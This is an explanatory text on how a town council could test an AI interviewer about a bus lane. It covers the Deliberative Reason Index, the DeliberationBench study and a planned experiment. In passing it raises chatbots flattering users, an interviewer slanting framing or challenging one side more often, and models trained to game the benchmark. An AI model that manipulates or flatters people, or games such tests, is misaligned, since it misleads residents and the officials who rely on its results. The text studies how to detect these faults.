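People can know the facts and still take positions that have little to do with them. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how well group members' positions fit their reasons. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) explain the method in *How Deliberation Happens*. Participants say how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a short list of policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers then calculate how similar the two people's views of the statements are and how similar their rankings are. Two people should agree about the policies to about the same degree as they agree about the statements.

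Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula that amounts to

$$\text{DRI}=1-2\times\text{average}\,\big|\rho_C-\rho_P\big|$$

Here $\rho_C$ is the correlation between two people's views of the considerations, and $\rho_P$ is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Each runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The average covers all pairs. The score is 1 if the two correlations match for every pair, and 0 if they differ by 0.5 on average.

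Rosa's ranking of the lanes (none, short, long) and Henrik's (long, none, short) have a correlation of −0.5. Suppose their views of the considerations have a correlation, $\rho_C$, of 0.3. The gap between the two correlations is 0.8, so a group of these two would score 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Now suppose they talk and discover that they disagree as much about what matters as about what to do, so $\rho_C$ falls to −0.5. If their rankings stay the same, the score rises to 1, although they agree less than before.

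So a group can score high without consensus. The shopkeepers and the anti-car campaigners, who both wanted the lane but for opposite reasons, would lower a group's score even though they agree. This makes the index a poor guide when the council values an agreement because it doesn't depend on shared reasons.

One of Niemeyer and colleagues' cases resembles the bus lane example. Twelve members of a citizens' jury in Queensland considered the future of a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. Their five options ranged from paving it to closing it, and the considerations included "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism." Before the jury met, its members agreed about many of the considerations, but their preferences didn't reflect this agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this on misleading campaigns by both sides. The jury's score rose from −0.07 to 0.49.

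Scores rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied. In a study in Uppsala, they rose in both groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only filled in the surveys. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had usable surveys from only 387 of the 722 participants across all the forums.

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how well participants' positions connect to their reasons, which the Discourse Quality Index does not. Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on topics that citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but their DRI gains were small and depended on the topic. People can also discuss an issue politely without connecting their positions to their reasons.

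*Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) points out that the survey's lists of statements must be complete, so a council would have to prepare them carefully. If no statement mentions people who can't walk far, Rosa's ranking will look unconnected to her reasons.

Even random answers can score well. *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index* (Veri, 2026) simulated groups whose members answered at random, and their average score was 0.39 with 30 people and 0.68 with 100. The simulations used a variant of the index that splits the group in two and, within each half, correlates people's answers on each statement with their answers on each policy. With more people, random correlations get closer to zero, and two correlations near zero look like a match. A correction that gives such matches less credit brings the averages to about 0.13 and −0.09. The formula above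 compares pairs of people, so group size shouldn't matter, but random answers about 30 statements and five policies would still score about 0.1. A council should therefore compare its scores with those of a control group.

A more serious worry is that a slanted interviewer could raise the score. If it persuaded everyone to see the lane as a question of fairness to bus passengers, their reasons and positions might fit together very well. Niemeyer and colleagues think experts' framing is unlikely to explain their results, because deliberative forums provide balanced information and advocates from different sides. A private interview with one language model may provide neither.

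### Later endorsement and equal treatment

The council could also let people judge their own changes of mind. A month after the interview, it could show Rosa her earlier and later ratings and ask which she stands by. This respects her judgment more than any test the council sets, and the delay gives short-lived enthusiasm time to fade.

But the influence being tested may also affect her later judgment. In the Swedish experiments with altered answers, many people were still closer to the false answer a week later. Feeling in control doesn't show that a change was for the better. *Beyond argumentation* reports that participants felt equally in control in every condition, which rules out an obvious sense of being pushed, but people often can't tell how much a conversation has influenced them. Steadier opinions, one of the effects Blumenau looked for, aren't enough either, since a prejudice can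 be very steady.

Equal treatment means challenging supporters and opponents of a proposal equally often and equally strongly, but it needn't change both groups' opinions equally. If most opponents are wrong about how much time the proposal would save and most supporters are right, an honest interviewer will change more opponents' minds than supporters'. A shift in one direction is therefore a reason to read the transcripts, but it doesn't prove that the interviewer is biased.

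### DeliberationBench

Another test is whether an AI moves opinions in the same direction as a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as its standard. People who disagree about a policy might still accept it as a fair way to change minds.

The researchers took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four deliberative polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Three of the polls, from the *America in One Room* series, covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. The fourth, organised with Meta, was a forum on how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed too much since the polls.

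They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States, who rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six language models and rated the proposals again. The models were leading or popular at the time and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, for an average of ten minutes. The rest, the control group, talked about travel. Their chatbot was instructed to avoid other subjects, because people who had just answered questions about policy might otherwise have brought up policy. The control group was especially important for the proposals about chatbots, since using a chatbot could itself change people's opinions of chatbots.

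About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the *America in One Room* proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These are gross changes, so they include some random variation.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after the conversations with the average shift in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated for both sets of proposals (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), meaning chance alone would rarely produce correlations that strong. There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although people liked some much more than others.

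This is good evidence that the conversations and the polls tended to push opinion in similar ways, but a correlation can hide important differences. Suppose a poll moves support for three proposals by +0.4, 0 and −0.4 points, while a chatbot moves it by +0.9, +0.5 and +0.1. The correlation is perfect, even though the chatbot raised support for the third proposal, which the poll made less popular.

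The spread of opinion (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the original polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 on the *America in One Room* proposals and by 0.10 on the proposals about chatbots. The rise was statistically significant on its own but not in comparison with the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and showed no detectable change after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Another possible reason is that participants were talking to a chatbot rather than to neighbours who disagreed with them.

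The researchers warn developers against training models to score well on the benchmark. In the blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt explain that a perfect correlation isn't the ideal, because a different random sample of people might have changed their minds differently in the same poll, and a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. Hewitt and colleagues add that a model might sometimes improve on the poll, for example by offering information the participants never heard. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate, and want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

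The warning seems right, because a company that trained a model to reproduce the polls' results would be deciding beforehand what opinions people should end up with, and flattery might produce those opinions as effectively as good reasons would.

DeliberationBench also tested open discussion rather than asking people for their reasons. The suggested opening message asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner, and the chatbot could supply facts and arguments. An interviewer that only asks questions offers nothing like a poll's briefing materials, so it might not change people's opinions. It would then score poorly on the benchmark, but leaving opinions unchanged could be exactly what the council wants from a tool for finding out what residents think.

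### Six standards, one result

Suppose the council interviews 1,000 residents, half of them for the lane and half against. Afterwards, 100 opponents have become supporters and nobody has moved the other way, while opinions in the control group have stayed the same. The council then applies each standard:

| Standard | Invented finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share who know that the lane saves about four minutes rises from 30% to 70% | Better |
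| Knowledge | The average quiz score rises from 4 to 6 out of 10, but only on facts that favour the lane | Better, but lopsided |
| Deliberative Reason Index | The score rises from 0.20 to 0.35, with no rise in the control group | Better |
| Later endorsement | A month later, 70 of the 100 stand by their new view | Mostly better |
| Equal treatment | The interviewer challenged 450 of the 500 opponents and 50 of the 500 supporters | Worse |
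| Deliberative poll | In a poll on the same plan, support fell from 50% to 45% | Worse |

The council shouldn't settle this by counting verdicts, because the unequal treatment casts doubt on several of the good results. The 70 people who stand by their new view may never have heard the case against the lane, and their reasons may fit their positions because they have heard only one side. The poll's result points the same way, but it would be weak evidence alone, because a persuasive expert could have swayed the participants.

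The gain in accuracy is real even if other things went wrong. The council should keep the facts about the time savings, rewrite the instructions so that the interviewer challenges both sides, and ask the residents again. More generally, it makes sense to require accuracy and equal treatment, and to use the other standards to find problems that those two miss.

### A test plan for the council's interviewer

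To detect an effect of size $d$ in a comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about $16/d^2$ people in each. For a small effect of 0.2, that is 16/0.04 = 400. The council could proceed as follows:

1. It publishes the plan in advance, including the measures and the results that would make it change or withdraw the interviewer.
2. It recruits 2,000 residents and randomly assigns 500 each to a chat with an AI about pets, the main interview questions on paper, a human interviewer or the AI interviewer. Each activity takes about ten minutes. If a fifth of the residents drop out, 400 will remain in each group.
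3. A random half of each group rates the lane beforehand, among questions about library hours and rubbish collection.
4. Afterwards, everyone rates the lane, ranks five versions of the plan and rates 25 statements about it. They also take a ten-question quiz, with five facts that supporters chose and five that opponents chose. The council then offers them a place at an evening discussion with people who disagree with them.
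5. Four weeks later, the council repeats the ratings and the quiz with everyone it can reach, including those who quit. It shows people who have changed their minds both of their answers, in random order, and asks which one it should use.
6. Two readers who don't know how anyone's opinion changed examine 100 AI interviews with supporters and 100 with opponents. They count the objections, rate how strong they are and note whether the interviewer responded to people's answers.

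The council should then report three measures separately for people who began as supporters, opponents or undecided: the net change, the gross change minus the control group's, and the change in extremity. The last two will be less precise, since only half the residents gave an early rating. The council can compare the groups' DRI scores without an early survey of the statements, because it assigned the groups at random. Comparing the results for the lane with those of a deliberative poll would add little, since DeliberationBench relied on 65 proposals and the council has only one.

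The council should also decide beforehand what to do about bad results. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, a d of 0.2 is half a point. If the AI group's average ends up more than half a point from the control group's, the council could use the interviews only to learn people's reasons, and measure support with a separate vote or an earlier rating. If the readers find that the interviewer challenges one side more often or more strongly, the council should correct the interviewer and test it again, even if the average hasn't moved.

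Two thousand people would be a fifth of the town's adults, so the council would probably have to pay participants or share the test with neighbouring towns. The AI interviews would cost very little. Austin and colleagues estimated less than one cent each at March 2025 prices, compared with the $3 they paid each participant. The human interviewers would need about 83 hours for their 500 conversations. When the council changes the model or its instructions, it can repeat the experiment with just the AI interview and the chat about pets, which would take 1,000 people and no human interviewers.
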